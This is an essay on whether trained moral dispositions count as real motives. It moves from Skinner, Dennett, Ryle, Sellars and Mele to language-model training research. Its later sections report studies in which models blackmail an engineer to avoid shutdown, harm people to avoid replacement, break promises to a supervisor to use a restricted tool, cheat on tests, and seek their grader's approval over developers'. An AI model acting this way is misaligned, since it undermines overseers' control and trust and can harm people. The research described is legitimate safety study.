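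## Whether a trained origin makes the result mere training

Even if Sam runs after the woman purely because she needs her purse, years of praise and scolding may have taught him to care. Step 2 of the argument from the station platform implies that his concern would then be *only* a trained disposition. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner held a similar view about adults as well as children.

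### Skinner on intention and credit

Skinner argued in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) that when we claim to change people's beliefs or wishes, we change only how likely they are to act in certain ways. Someone who has often crossed a floor safely will walk across it again, and we say he believes it will hold him. We can also get him to cross by telling him it is solid, but Skinner thought this works only because of earlier experience. On frozen lakes, for example, people learn that the ice usually holds where others call it safe. Later they forget how they learned this, so the effect of reassurance looks like an event inside the mind. Skinner treated intentions the same way, writing that we reward certain behaviour but "we do not give a person a purpose or an intention".

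Suppose a child is using a knife dangerously. His parents could let him cut himself, spank him, or say "Bad!" if earlier punishments have made that word unpleasant. They could also explain that he should never cut towards himself. Skinner held that even this explanation, which seems to appeal to the child's reason, depends on a great deal of earlier conditioning, through which he learned to respond to instructions at all. Skinner could have said the same about the boys in Parke's experiment who heard that the toys might break.

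Skinner also did not think that people outgrow control. On his account, a child who no longer needs reminding to leave for school depends on the clock instead of her parents. If Sam returns purses even on an empty platform, Skinner's view implies that past approval still controls him, but that the control is harder to see.

This is also how Skinner explained moral credit. "We withhold credit when the causes are conspicuous," he wrote in the book's chapter on dignity, as quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2021). The Foundation also quotes his remark that the credit due to a person seems to approach zero as the evidence about behaviour grows. These general claims extend naturally to duty. Someone who keeps a promise that is hard to keep, when nobody is watching, seems to deserve special praise. On Skinner's account, she gets it because we can't see the approval and disapproval that made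 her keep promises. If he was right, once we know how she learned the norm, we have nothing more to learn about what moves her.

### Explaining and explaining away

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to Skinner in "Skinner Skinned", an essay in *Brainstorms* (1978). He agreed that psychology can't end with wants and beliefs. If we say that Tom took the uptown bus because he wanted to go to Macy's and believed the store was uptown, we assume that Tom is rational enough to put the two together, and psychology has to explain that rationality. But an explanation can be true without being the last one, just as the American flag is red, white and blue even though it consists of colourless atoms.

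Sometimes explaining a behaviour shows that it is less intelligent than it looks. A *Sphex* wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. On one occasion, a wasp did this forty times. Dennett thought that we stop considering the wasp intelligent because the explanation of her behaviour is so simple, not merely because there is one. Skinner had found similarly simple explanations for the behaviour of pigeons, and he assumed that human behaviour would have them too.

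People are harder to explain in this way because they deal sensibly with situations they have never met. Someone facing a robber for the first time will usually hand over his wallet, although nobody has ever rewarded him for doing that. Skinner has to suppose that the man has had similar experiences, but can't specify how they were similar. Perhaps most of the threats the man had met before went away when he apologised. Dennett's explanation is that the man wants to avoid being hurt and thinks he can do so by giving the robber what he asks for.

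A follower of Skinner could answer that the man has heard stories about robbers, or that people have rewarded him for following instructions. Dennett replies that the one relevant thing such histories have in common is that each could have taught him the same fact. To describe what they share, Skinner would need the vocabulary of knowledge and belief he wanted to avoid.

Dennett also described what would prove him wrong. If people still gave up their wallets after the robber had shown that his gun was empty, or while policemen stood on either side of him, Skinner would have shown that their apparent reasoning was only conditioning. We can look for similar evidence in Sam's case. Suppose the woman tells him she left the purse on the bench for her sister to collect. If he keeps pressing it into her hands, his behaviour looks rather mechanical, like the wasp's.

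Dennett's reply shows that an intention can be real even if conditioning explains it. But the reply applies equally to Nora and Sam, since wanting praise is as real as wanting to help. Skinner tried to determine from the children's history alone what they had learned and what motivates them. Dennett shows that their history alone can't settle either question, and he leaves both open.

Skinner was right that finding the cause of an action can reduce the credit we give for it, but whether it does depends on the kind of cause. If we learn that someone promised Nora an ice cream, we may think less of what she did. But if we learn that Sam's grandmother taught him to notice when people are in trouble, we needn't think any less of him. The ice cream replaces the kinder motive we might have credited Nora with, while the grandmother's teaching explains how Sam came to have his. People can therefore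 keep credit for what they do even when the cause is known.

### Aristotle and the courtyard of habit

Aristotle thought that a good upbringing relies heavily on habit and should teach children to take pleasure in the right things. We become builders by building, and in the same way "we become just by doing just actions", as Vigani quotes him in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*.

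Aristotle held that people become just by doing just actions. This seems circular, because someone who does just actions seems to be just already. He answered in the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a learner can do what a just person would do without doing it in the way a just person does. A pupil may write something grammatical by luck, or because a teacher told him what to write, without knowing grammar. To act justly, a person must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a settled character.

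Nora knows what she is doing, but she chooses it for praise. Sam may meet Aristotle's first two conditions, knowing what he is doing and choosing it for its own sake, though few six-year-olds have the settled character required by the third. The conditions concern what motivates people now and how reliably, so Aristotle could accept that reward and punishment had helped to produce the motive.

In 1963 the British philosopher R. S. Peters described what he called the paradox of moral education. Children have to "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition" (quoted in Harðarson, *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, 2021). If parents teach a child to do things out of habit, it is unclear how she comes to ask whether she should do them. Harðarson points out that this is a dilemma for Aristotle's followers, not a logical contradiction. *On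 R. S. Peters' "reason and habit"* (2021) traces some of the difficulty to Kant, because Peters had read Kant's contrast between obeying others and governing oneself into Aristotle.

Vigani thinks the paradox depends on seeing habit as mindless repetition. Her counterexample is the way parents teach children to say "please" and "thank you". The parents use the words themselves, and the child starts to copy them. When she forgets, they repeat her request with "please" added. Later they ask, "What do you say?", and eventually they just raise an eyebrow, which gives her nothing to copy, so she has to work out what she forgot. She may come to feel ashamed of forgetting and proud of remembering, because she sees herself as a person who says "please" and "thank you".

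A child could plausibly move from habit to reason this way, but she could also stop halfway. She might learn only what a raised eyebrow means, or take pride in her manners without feeling grateful to anyone. Vigani accepts that coercion or mindless conditioning could produce the same polite words. Her example shows that training in habits can leave room for reflection, but not how often reflection follows. Peters himself thought the puzzle was partly a matter for developmental research.

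### Drill, training and judgment

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished *drill*, which he also called conditioning, from *training*. In drill, a recruit repeats the movements for sloping arms until he can do them "in his sleep". Training includes plenty of drill but also uses criticism and example to develop the learner's own judgment. The same recruit needs training to read maps, because drill alone can't teach him the judgment that map-reading requires.

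Drill produces a habit of doing the same thing each time, whereas training produces a skill, which a person adjusts according to how the last attempt went. Ryle's example is a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind. He tests his footing, saves his strength and avoids repeating his mistakes, so he is still learning as he walks.

Ryle also had an answer to the phrase "only a trained disposition". Some dispositions are simple, such as the brittleness of glass, which breaks when something hits it, but others show themselves in countless ways. To convey the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to show her in many situations, because no single reaction sums it up. If Sam's concern for other people is a disposition, it is of this second kind, and we can call it trained without belittling it. It might lead him to run after the woman, to keep her purse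 from a stranger who claims it, or to leave it where it is because she is coming back.

We can seldom tell from one act which sort of disposition produced it. When a soldier hits the bull's eye, we need to see his next few shots, or hear how he advises his neighbour to allow for the wind, before we can tell whether it was skill or luck.

Ryle's distinction describes what a person has learned, but not their motives. A skilled pickpocket, for example, uses judgment to steal. The distinction is also less sharp than his examples suggest. Vigani cites the philosopher Will Small, who observes that top athletes and musicians spend a lot of time on drills. Practice can also improve what people notice. Expert cricket batters can predict where a ball will bounce from the bowler's stride and release, and Vigani suggests that moral habits train attention in a similar way. Sam may see that the woman is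 in trouble before Leo does because his parents have often pointed such things out.

### How a learner comes to know the rule

Ryle noted that a boy can learn chess without ever hearing the rules, by watching which of his moves other players accept. Those players already know the rules. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used this kind of dependence to solve a puzzle about how anyone learns to follow rules in the first place. He set out the puzzle, which concerns language, in 1954:

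1. Suppose that learning a language means learning to obey its rules.
2. To obey a rule, and not just happen to do what it requires, a learner must understand it.
3. A rule for using the word "red" is a sentence about that word. To understand it, the learner needs a language for talking about words.
4. She has to learn that language too, which means obeying its rules, and to understand those she needs yet another language.
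5. So she can never start.

A similar regress threatens anyone who is learning moral norms.

Children's early words don't fit the rules by luck, so we can't avoid the regress by supposing that beginners merely happen to do what the rules require. Sellars instead proposed a middle case, which he called *pattern-governed behaviour*. Bees' dances follow a pattern because natural selection favoured it, though no bee has the pattern in mind. Sellars argued in *Meaning as Functional Classification* (1974) that parents can shape a child's speech in a similar way, by encouraging what fits the pattern and discouraging what doesn't. Unlike natural selection, parents know what they are aiming at.

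Sellars described two kinds of rule that make this possible. An *ought-to-be* is a standard for how things should be, such as that children should respond to red things with the word "red". An *ought-to-do* is a rule about what someone should do, in this case what parents should do to get their children to speak that way. The child can meet the ought-to-be before she understands it, because her parents understand and obey the ought-to-do.

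Sellars's other example of an ought-to-be is closer to morality. It is correct to feel sorrow for someone who is bereaved, although feeling sorrow isn't an action. A father can hardly order his daughter to feel it, but he can take her to visit the widow next door and let her see that he is sad.

The child then learns to talk about words and actions as well as tables and rain. This lets her notice her own mistakes, correct her brother's, and eventually propose a better rule. By then, as Sellars put it, she can train herself. He thought children grope towards all the levels at once rather than one at a time.

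We might still ask who trained the first trainers. The comparison with bees suggests that a pattern can exist before anyone has it in mind, but it is only an analogy. Sellars's account also doesn't remove the problem that any set of corrections fits several rules. It does give a coherent story of how a child begins with conditioned responses and ends up understanding a norm, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks conditioning can teach only responses. But it doesn't address the complaint about Leo, who understands the norm perfectly well and is thinking about a banknote.

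### Values implanted overnight

The philosopher Alfred Mele gave a reason to think that a person's history matters even when their present motives seem fine. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he described two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works very hard because, having thought about her life, she values philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he has brainwashers study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, thinks it over and wholeheartedly approves.

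Beth's devotion doesn't seem to be her own in the way Ann's is, though they now value the same things for the same reasons. Mele concluded that someone's present state of mind isn't enough to show whether she governs her own life. He later made a similar argument about blame. Chuck enjoys killing people, and when he was younger he worked to overcome his qualms about cruelty. Sally is a kind woman until manipulators give her Chuck's values one night. She kills a neighbour the next day, but she is much harder to blame than Chuck.

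Mele thinks the manipulation is a problem because it bypassed Sally's capacity to control her own mental life. She had no chance to compare the new values with her old ones or to resist them, and she can't simply discard them. A friend who persuaded her to change her mind would have had to engage that capacity.

Suppose that someone gave Leo all of Sam's concern for other people overnight. He would run after the woman for her sake, and he would understand why people should return purses. We could object only to how he came to care. Mele's argument therefore makes the origin of a motive important again for deciding whether Leo deserves credit, but it gives no reason to doubt that he cares.

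Some philosophers deny that origin matters even for credit. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1975 that if a person identifies with what moves him, it doesn't matter how he came to do so. Nailer holds that his basic kind of moral agency doesn't depend on an agent's causal history, because it requires only the ability to act from good or ill will. These views seem to imply that Sally is to blame, which is hard to accept on the first morning. It would be easier to accept if she were still killing people ten years later, after plenty of time to reflect.

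### Taking responsibility

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave history a different role in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They held that a person is responsible for an act if the process that led to it, which they called a *mechanism*, meets two requirements. The mechanism must respond to reasons. When she acts from it, she must be able to recognise a sensible range of reasons for doing otherwise, including moral ones, and to act on at least some of them. The mechanism must also be her own, and it becomes her own when she *takes responsibility* for it. This involves three things:

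- She sees herself as the source of her behaviour and knows that her choices affect the world.
- She accepts that other people can fairly praise, blame or resent her for what she does.
- She bases this view of herself on the evidence, in an appropriate way.

An ordinary upbringing encourages all three. When a father says, "He's crying because you pushed him," his daughter learns that she makes things happen and that others will hold her to account. She gradually comes to take responsibility, without having to decide to, as she finds that people treat her as responsible, usually with good reason. Sally came to take responsibility for her ordinary way of making decisions in the same way, but she has never taken responsibility for a mechanism that manipulators installed.

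The manipulators could also have given their victim the right view of herself. Fischer and Ravizza replied that she would not then have based that view on the evidence in an appropriate way. But they didn't fully define "appropriate", and their account relies on that word for much of the distinction between a parent and a brainwasher. It also seems to excuse an adult who reads some philosophy, decides that nobody is ever responsible, and stops seeing himself as a fair target for blame.

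Like Mele's argument, this one is about how people came to be the way they are. Nora could pass the test easily. She may know that she makes her own choices and that people can fairly blame her for them, and still return the purse to win praise.

### Where upbringing ends and manipulation begins

Parents start teaching a child values before she can assess what they teach, so at first she has no capacity for assessment that they could bypass. That helps to excuse ordinary parents, but it would also excuse anyone else who trained a child early enough. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers proposed in 2008 that early training is acceptable if it doesn't prevent the child from becoming responsible for her conduct when she is older.

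In Susan Wolf's 1987 example, JoJo is the son of a sadistic dictator. He spends his childhood at his father's side, admires him and comes to share his values. As an adult he sends people to be tortured on a whim, and he is happy with the sort of man he is. Wolf argued that JoJo isn't responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Huckleberry Finn also grew up among people who taught him something terrible, that slavery was right, but he could still learn from Jim.

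Some upbringings are closer to manipulation than others. A child who has been told "it hurts him" can later use the same reason to criticise one of her parents' rules. Such criticism is much harder for a child whose parents punish questions and keep her away from anyone who might answer them differently. The difference is one of degree, and many families do some of both.

Derk Pereboom doubts that any such line can protect responsibility. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), he described four versions of Plum, a man who commits murder for selfish reasons. In the first, scientists control Plum's brain from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life. In the third, his family and community trained him rigorously when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he had an ordinary life in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. All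 four can respond to reasons and approve of their own desires. Pereboom argued that the first Plum isn't responsible, that nothing relevant changes from one version to the next, and that the last Plum therefore isn't responsible either.

One reply is that Pereboom leaves out what happens after the training. By adulthood, most people have met others who disagree with their parents, found their parents wrong about some things, and kept some of their norms while dropping others. Sam has hardly begun to do this at six. Pereboom could answer that earlier events determined these revisions too. If so, Sam will never deserve credit for returning purses, but neither would someone who worked out the norm alone, without being praised.

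## What language models learn when they are trained on norms

We can't tell what a learner has learned from its history of rewards alone. But researchers can copy a language model halfway through its training, teach the two copies opposite things and compare what they do, which nobody could do with a child.

Much of this research concerns *language models*, systems that write text one piece at a time, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. Developers usually train them in three stages, and only the last stage uses reward.

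### Prediction, examples and scores

In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. Developers give it an enormous collection of human writing, and at each point it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.) Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce this quantity:

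loss = −log(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

Suppose a story reads "He ran after the woman and gave the purse", and the next word is "back". A model that gave "back" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, while one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. To predict stories, court reports and advice columns well, a model has to learn a great deal about who owns what, what people resent and how they excuse themselves, and it also learns how thieves talk. It learns this without anyone telling it that returning purses is good.

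In the second stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model with the same loss on a much smaller set of examples, typically conversations in which an assistant answers well. This is more like copying a good example than like conditioning, since no answer earns a reward.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, a program that checks whether code works, or another model that predicts which answers people prefer. A common objective is to maximise

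J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score. The policy π_θ is the probabilities that a model with parameters θ gives to its possible answers, and E is an average over prompts and answers. KL measures how far those probabilities have moved from π_ref, the model as it was before this stage. The model is penalised for moving, and β sets the size of that penalty. Training raises the average score while limiting how far the model moves from where it started. Some developers leave out the penalty.

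Without the penalty, a simple approximation to each step of training is:

change in an answer's probability = step size × its probability × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a user finds a purse and asks a language model what to do. At first the model recommends the lost-property office 60% of the time and keeping the cash 40% of the time. The grader scores the first answer 1 and the second 0. With a step size of 0.5, the probability of the honest answer rises to 72%, then 82%, then 89% over three updates. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a more complicated rule of this general form, with added noise, for models trained on problems with checkable answers.

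### How far this is conditioning

The bracketed term in that rule works much like the prediction error in the toddler's learning. Training makes an answer more likely when it scores above average, and the updates get smaller as good answers become common.

The rule also multiplies by the answer's current probability, so reward can only strengthen answers that the model already gives some of the time. Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that even training with *random* rewards could improve reasoning in one family of models, Qwen. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes that if a model already tends to answer correctly and trains on a narrow range of problems, even a meaningless reward can reinforce its usual answers. Something similar happens in conditioning. Skinner reported in 1948 that pigeons fed at fixed intervals, whatever they did, began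 to repeat what they had happened to be doing when the food arrived.

A toddler whose father scolds her for pushing may not yet know the word "unfair", but a language model has trained on more moral argument than anyone could read in a lifetime before a grader scores its first answer. Training on those scores doesn't have to build an understanding of ownership from nothing, and a fairly small amount of it can bring out a whole pattern of behaviour that the model learned from human writing.

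Another difference is that the model doesn't have to want the reward. A hungry rat presses a lever for food because it wants food. A language model's score normally goes to the training algorithm, which changes the model's parameters, and the model needn't have any information about it. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models by their *cognitive patterns*, meaning computations inside a model that influence what it does. On this view, training gives some patterns more influence and others less. Similarly, a breeder who selects the gentlest dogs will get gentler dogs over time, even though the dogs aren't trying to please the breeder.

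This makes it harder to say what reward has produced. Reward could strengthen a fixed response, like the clerk's habit of handing back purses, or something like Sam's attention to what the other person needs. But a model trained on text about machine learning can also represent the fact that a grader will score its answer, and reward could strengthen a tendency to work out what the grader wants, as Nora does.

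### A test for intention

Researchers need a way to tell these possibilities apart without asking the model. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test that doesn't depend on what having an intention feels like. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for it were that outcome guaranteed. If Alice's plants were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't water them, so when she does water them, she intends to make them grow.

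The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative policy π′ that it could have followed:

E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

*U* is the agent's utility, a number for how good things are by its own standards. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its original policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes *Y* were guaranteed. If the right side is at least as large, the alternative would serve the agent at least as well, so *Y* was its reason for choosing the original policy. *Y* can contain several outcomes, since someone may give to charity both to help people and to look good. But it must contain only the outcomes needed to satisfy the inequality, so that side effects don't count. The full definition adds a similar condition on the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.

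In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose he values the insurance money at 10 and the garage at 6, and doesn't care about the car.

| What we guarantee | Burning the garage | Leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 |
| Bob gets the insurance money | 4 | 10 |
| Alice's car burns | 4 | 0 |

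If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would prefer to leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He would still prefer to start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

The definition also distinguishes Nora from Sam. If another passenger is certain to return the purse, Sam no longer needs to run, but Nora still does as long as adults praise only the child who hands it over. By Ward and colleagues' definition, only Sam runs so that the woman will get her purse back. In ordinary speech, we would say that both children intended her to have it. The definition captures what philosophers usually call a motive, and it resembles the experiments that tested whether two-year-olds were relieved when somebody else helped.

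Because a model's beliefs and utilities are hard to read, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test for intention. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. Asked whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance to the user.

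The test can give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably drew attention to what the instructions were for, but the test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Any sentence that researchers add to a prompt to guarantee an outcome may also have other effects on the response.

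An outcome is easier to guarantee in a video game. In CoinRun, a character runs through obstacles to collect a coin, and earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. It had learned to run right, even though the researchers had rewarded it for getting coins. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. If Ward and colleagues' test is right, only the second agent intended to get the coin, although both had trained on the same kind of reward.

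### Two copies with opposite beliefs

For a model that resembles Nora, changing what the grader rewards is the equivalent of moving the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

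A model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide, though. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please them in 39–42%. Telling a model in the prompt what its grader wants is also a poor method, because the model may not believe it, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want to see.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training. They generated news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated an invented fact as true, and trained the model to predict this text, as in its first stage of training. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a certain feature *f* and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. In the simplest tests, *f* was a way of writing a repeated operation in computer code, a choice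 that matters little to anyone.

The same team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result this way:

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here *G* is the grader, *D* is the developer, and ¬*f* is the opposite of *f*. The gap is how often the first copy produces *f*, minus how often the second copy does. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always followed the developer would have a gap of −100, and one that was unaffected by either would have a gap of zero.

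If a model reads many documents about a coding style and then uses it more, it may just have the style in mind, or it may have concluded that users like it too. Researchers therefore need two copies of the model to see whether its choice of style changes when the grader's preference does.

### The promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of o3 saved at several points during one reinforcement learning run, which trained the model to solve problems and included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers. The gaps changed much less when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation against one another, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to everybody.

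In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. These are the rates at which it broke its promise:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

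The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents about a ruthless grader hardly changed its behaviour. The documents about an honest grader made it keep its promise. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, whichever kind of grader the documents described.

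If reinforcement learning had merely conditioned the model to finish tasks, the two copies of the late version should have behaved similarly, like a rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit after it has eaten enough. They behaved very differently because of what they believed would bring reward. By the end of the run, the model was acting less from habit than before and more like an agent with a goal, which made its honesty less trustworthy.

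A test like this needs checking on models whose loyalties are already known. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each copy sided with the party it had learned to please. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average gap for gpt-oss-120b was 33 points before it learned to cheat and 86 points afterwards. The gap changed much less for a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5. This is consistent with Redwood's view that the second model had learned cheating less thoroughly.

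The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one company's model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ too much for this result to refute the original finding, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward. The o3 versions were also unfinished, and developers normally give a model safety training before they release it.

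The test can't show why a model wants to please its grader. Nora might want praise for its own sake or because well-behaved children get to stay up late. Similarly, a model might seek the grader's approval as its ultimate goal or to prevent developers from changing it, so that it can pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both motives. The difference would matter a great deal once graders lost their power over the model, because a model that had only been using their approval would have no further reason to behave well.

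### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Researchers fixed the problem in CoinRun by putting coins in more places, but varied training might make reward-seeking worse.

*Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis and sets out a toy mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The toy model divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that use a local skill. Each approach improves with practice, and reward makes the more successful one more common.

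Suppose developers can run 1,000 practice attempts. If they divide them evenly among 10 kinds of task, the skill specific to each kind gets at most 100 attempts of practice. With 100 kinds, it gets at most 10. But reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader is checking and providing that, applies to every task, so all 1,000 attempts can strengthen it if what the language model learns carries over perfectly between tasks. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was rare at the start.

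This depends on some strong assumptions. Reasoning about reward must give better results than the local skill on average, at least at first, and must carry over between tasks at least as well. The toy model also assumes that getting better at one approach doesn't help with the other, which its author admits is probably unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that thinking about the grader takes effort, and may not be worthwhile if the model still needs the local skill to do what the grader wants. Another thought that motives tied to a particular kind of task might make the best strategies for that kind of task easier to find. Measurements would help to settle such disagreements, and *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement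 learning.

A more basic problem with inferring a motive from this argument is that reward-seeking is not the only thing that carries over from task to task. Arithmetic does too, as one commenter noted, and so does trying to do what the user really wants. Variety could therefore favour helpfulness as much as reward-seeking, as long as graders give their highest scores to the answers that serve users best. It should favour reward-seeking most where the grader makes mistakes that a model can learn to exploit.

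Adding more tasks may not help developers tell the two apart, either. A developer can move the coin away from the end of the level, but a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will score well on every graded task.

### What reasons add to examples

Parents often explain why a rule matters so that a child will keep it when they are out of the room. Developers have tried something similar with language models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, a model working as an office assistant sometimes blackmailed an engineer after discovering that he planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The tests also gave models chances to sabotage research and frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

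The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation in very similar situations. Misconduct fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples using instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it more often explained the ethics of its choice. After training on the best set of these examples, the model misbehaved in about 3% of cases.

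In the most efficient examples, a *user* rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of this "difficult advice" worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples in which the assistant faced the dilemma, and the resulting model did better on a broader test of its conduct. It is hard to see how a model could acquire a stored response to the thought of blackmail from conversations in which somebody else needed advice. Similarly, the boys in Parke's experiment who knew that the toys might break could apply that reason to a toy nobody had mentioned.

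A rival explanation is that these examples were of higher quality. Besides asking for reasons, one set of instructions used to produce them told the assistant to oppose deception, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the answers may have differed in several ways. The researchers got similar results when they compared datasets of equal size, so the amount of data doesn't explain the effect, but the quality of the examples still might.

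Another of their experiments left out the last step in making the difficult advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%, so conversations about ethics were evidently not enough by themselves. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice or both, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. A stricter test would compare answers that recommend the same actions with equal care and differ only in whether they explain why.

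### Cheap cheese and American cheese

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) came closer to that stricter test by fine-tuning two copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the same conversations. The assistant in them expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Either a liking for cheap, widely available things or a liking for American things would explain these preferences.

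Before this fine-tuning, each copy had trained on invented documents about the principles behind the assistant's preferences. The first copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the second's by American culture. When asked about other subjects, the first copy tended to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second tended to support pro-American positions on economics and culture. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly, so the cheese conversations also contributed.

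The models' training examples fitted several rules, just as three-year-old Ada's scoldings for hitting her sister did. In terms of the Bayesian calculation, the documents changed how probable each rule was before training on any examples. No one could have predicted which value either copy would learn by knowing only which answers the developers had approved.

Li and colleagues used the same method to discourage misconduct. They wrote documents about why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and then fine-tuned models on simple conversations. In scenarios where a model could harm people to avoid being replaced, misconduct by Qwen2.5-32B fell from 68% to 5%, and by Qwen3-32B from 54% to 7%. Training on examples that included written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough of these examples, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without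 the documents. Explaining the principles may therefore mainly help a model learn more quickly what it can also learn from many good examples.

Reasons aren't the only thing that can help, either. Li and colleagues wrote three sets of guidance around the same five rules. One just stated the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added many more detailed rules until it was as long as the explanations. The explanations and the extra rules both reduced misconduct. Explanations were better at preventing one particular fault, in which a model twists a safety rule into an excuse for doing harm:

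| | Rules only | Rules with more detail | Rules with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

We would expect this if explanations help a model to see what a rule is for. But explanations might also work by leaving fewer ambiguities to exploit, which could make a model follow the rule more closely without making it care about the people the rule protects.

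### The same code for a different purpose

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that an unstated purpose can affect what a model learns. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with security flaws it did not mention. The model then sometimes gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were alarming, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

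In a control experiment, the researchers kept the flawed code but had the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. A model trained on these examples showed practically none of the alarming behaviour on the same questions.

The stated purpose of the flawed code affected GPT-4o's opinions about humanity, which would be surprising if training had only taught the model to produce such code. A better explanation is that the examples taught it what sort of character it was playing, and the purpose of the code was important evidence about that character. In the human writing that the model had already learned to predict, people who secretly sabotage someone's work tend to have other bad qualities, while teachers who provide flawed code for a class tend not to. Older children and adults also judge the same damage differently depending on what the person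 was trying to do.

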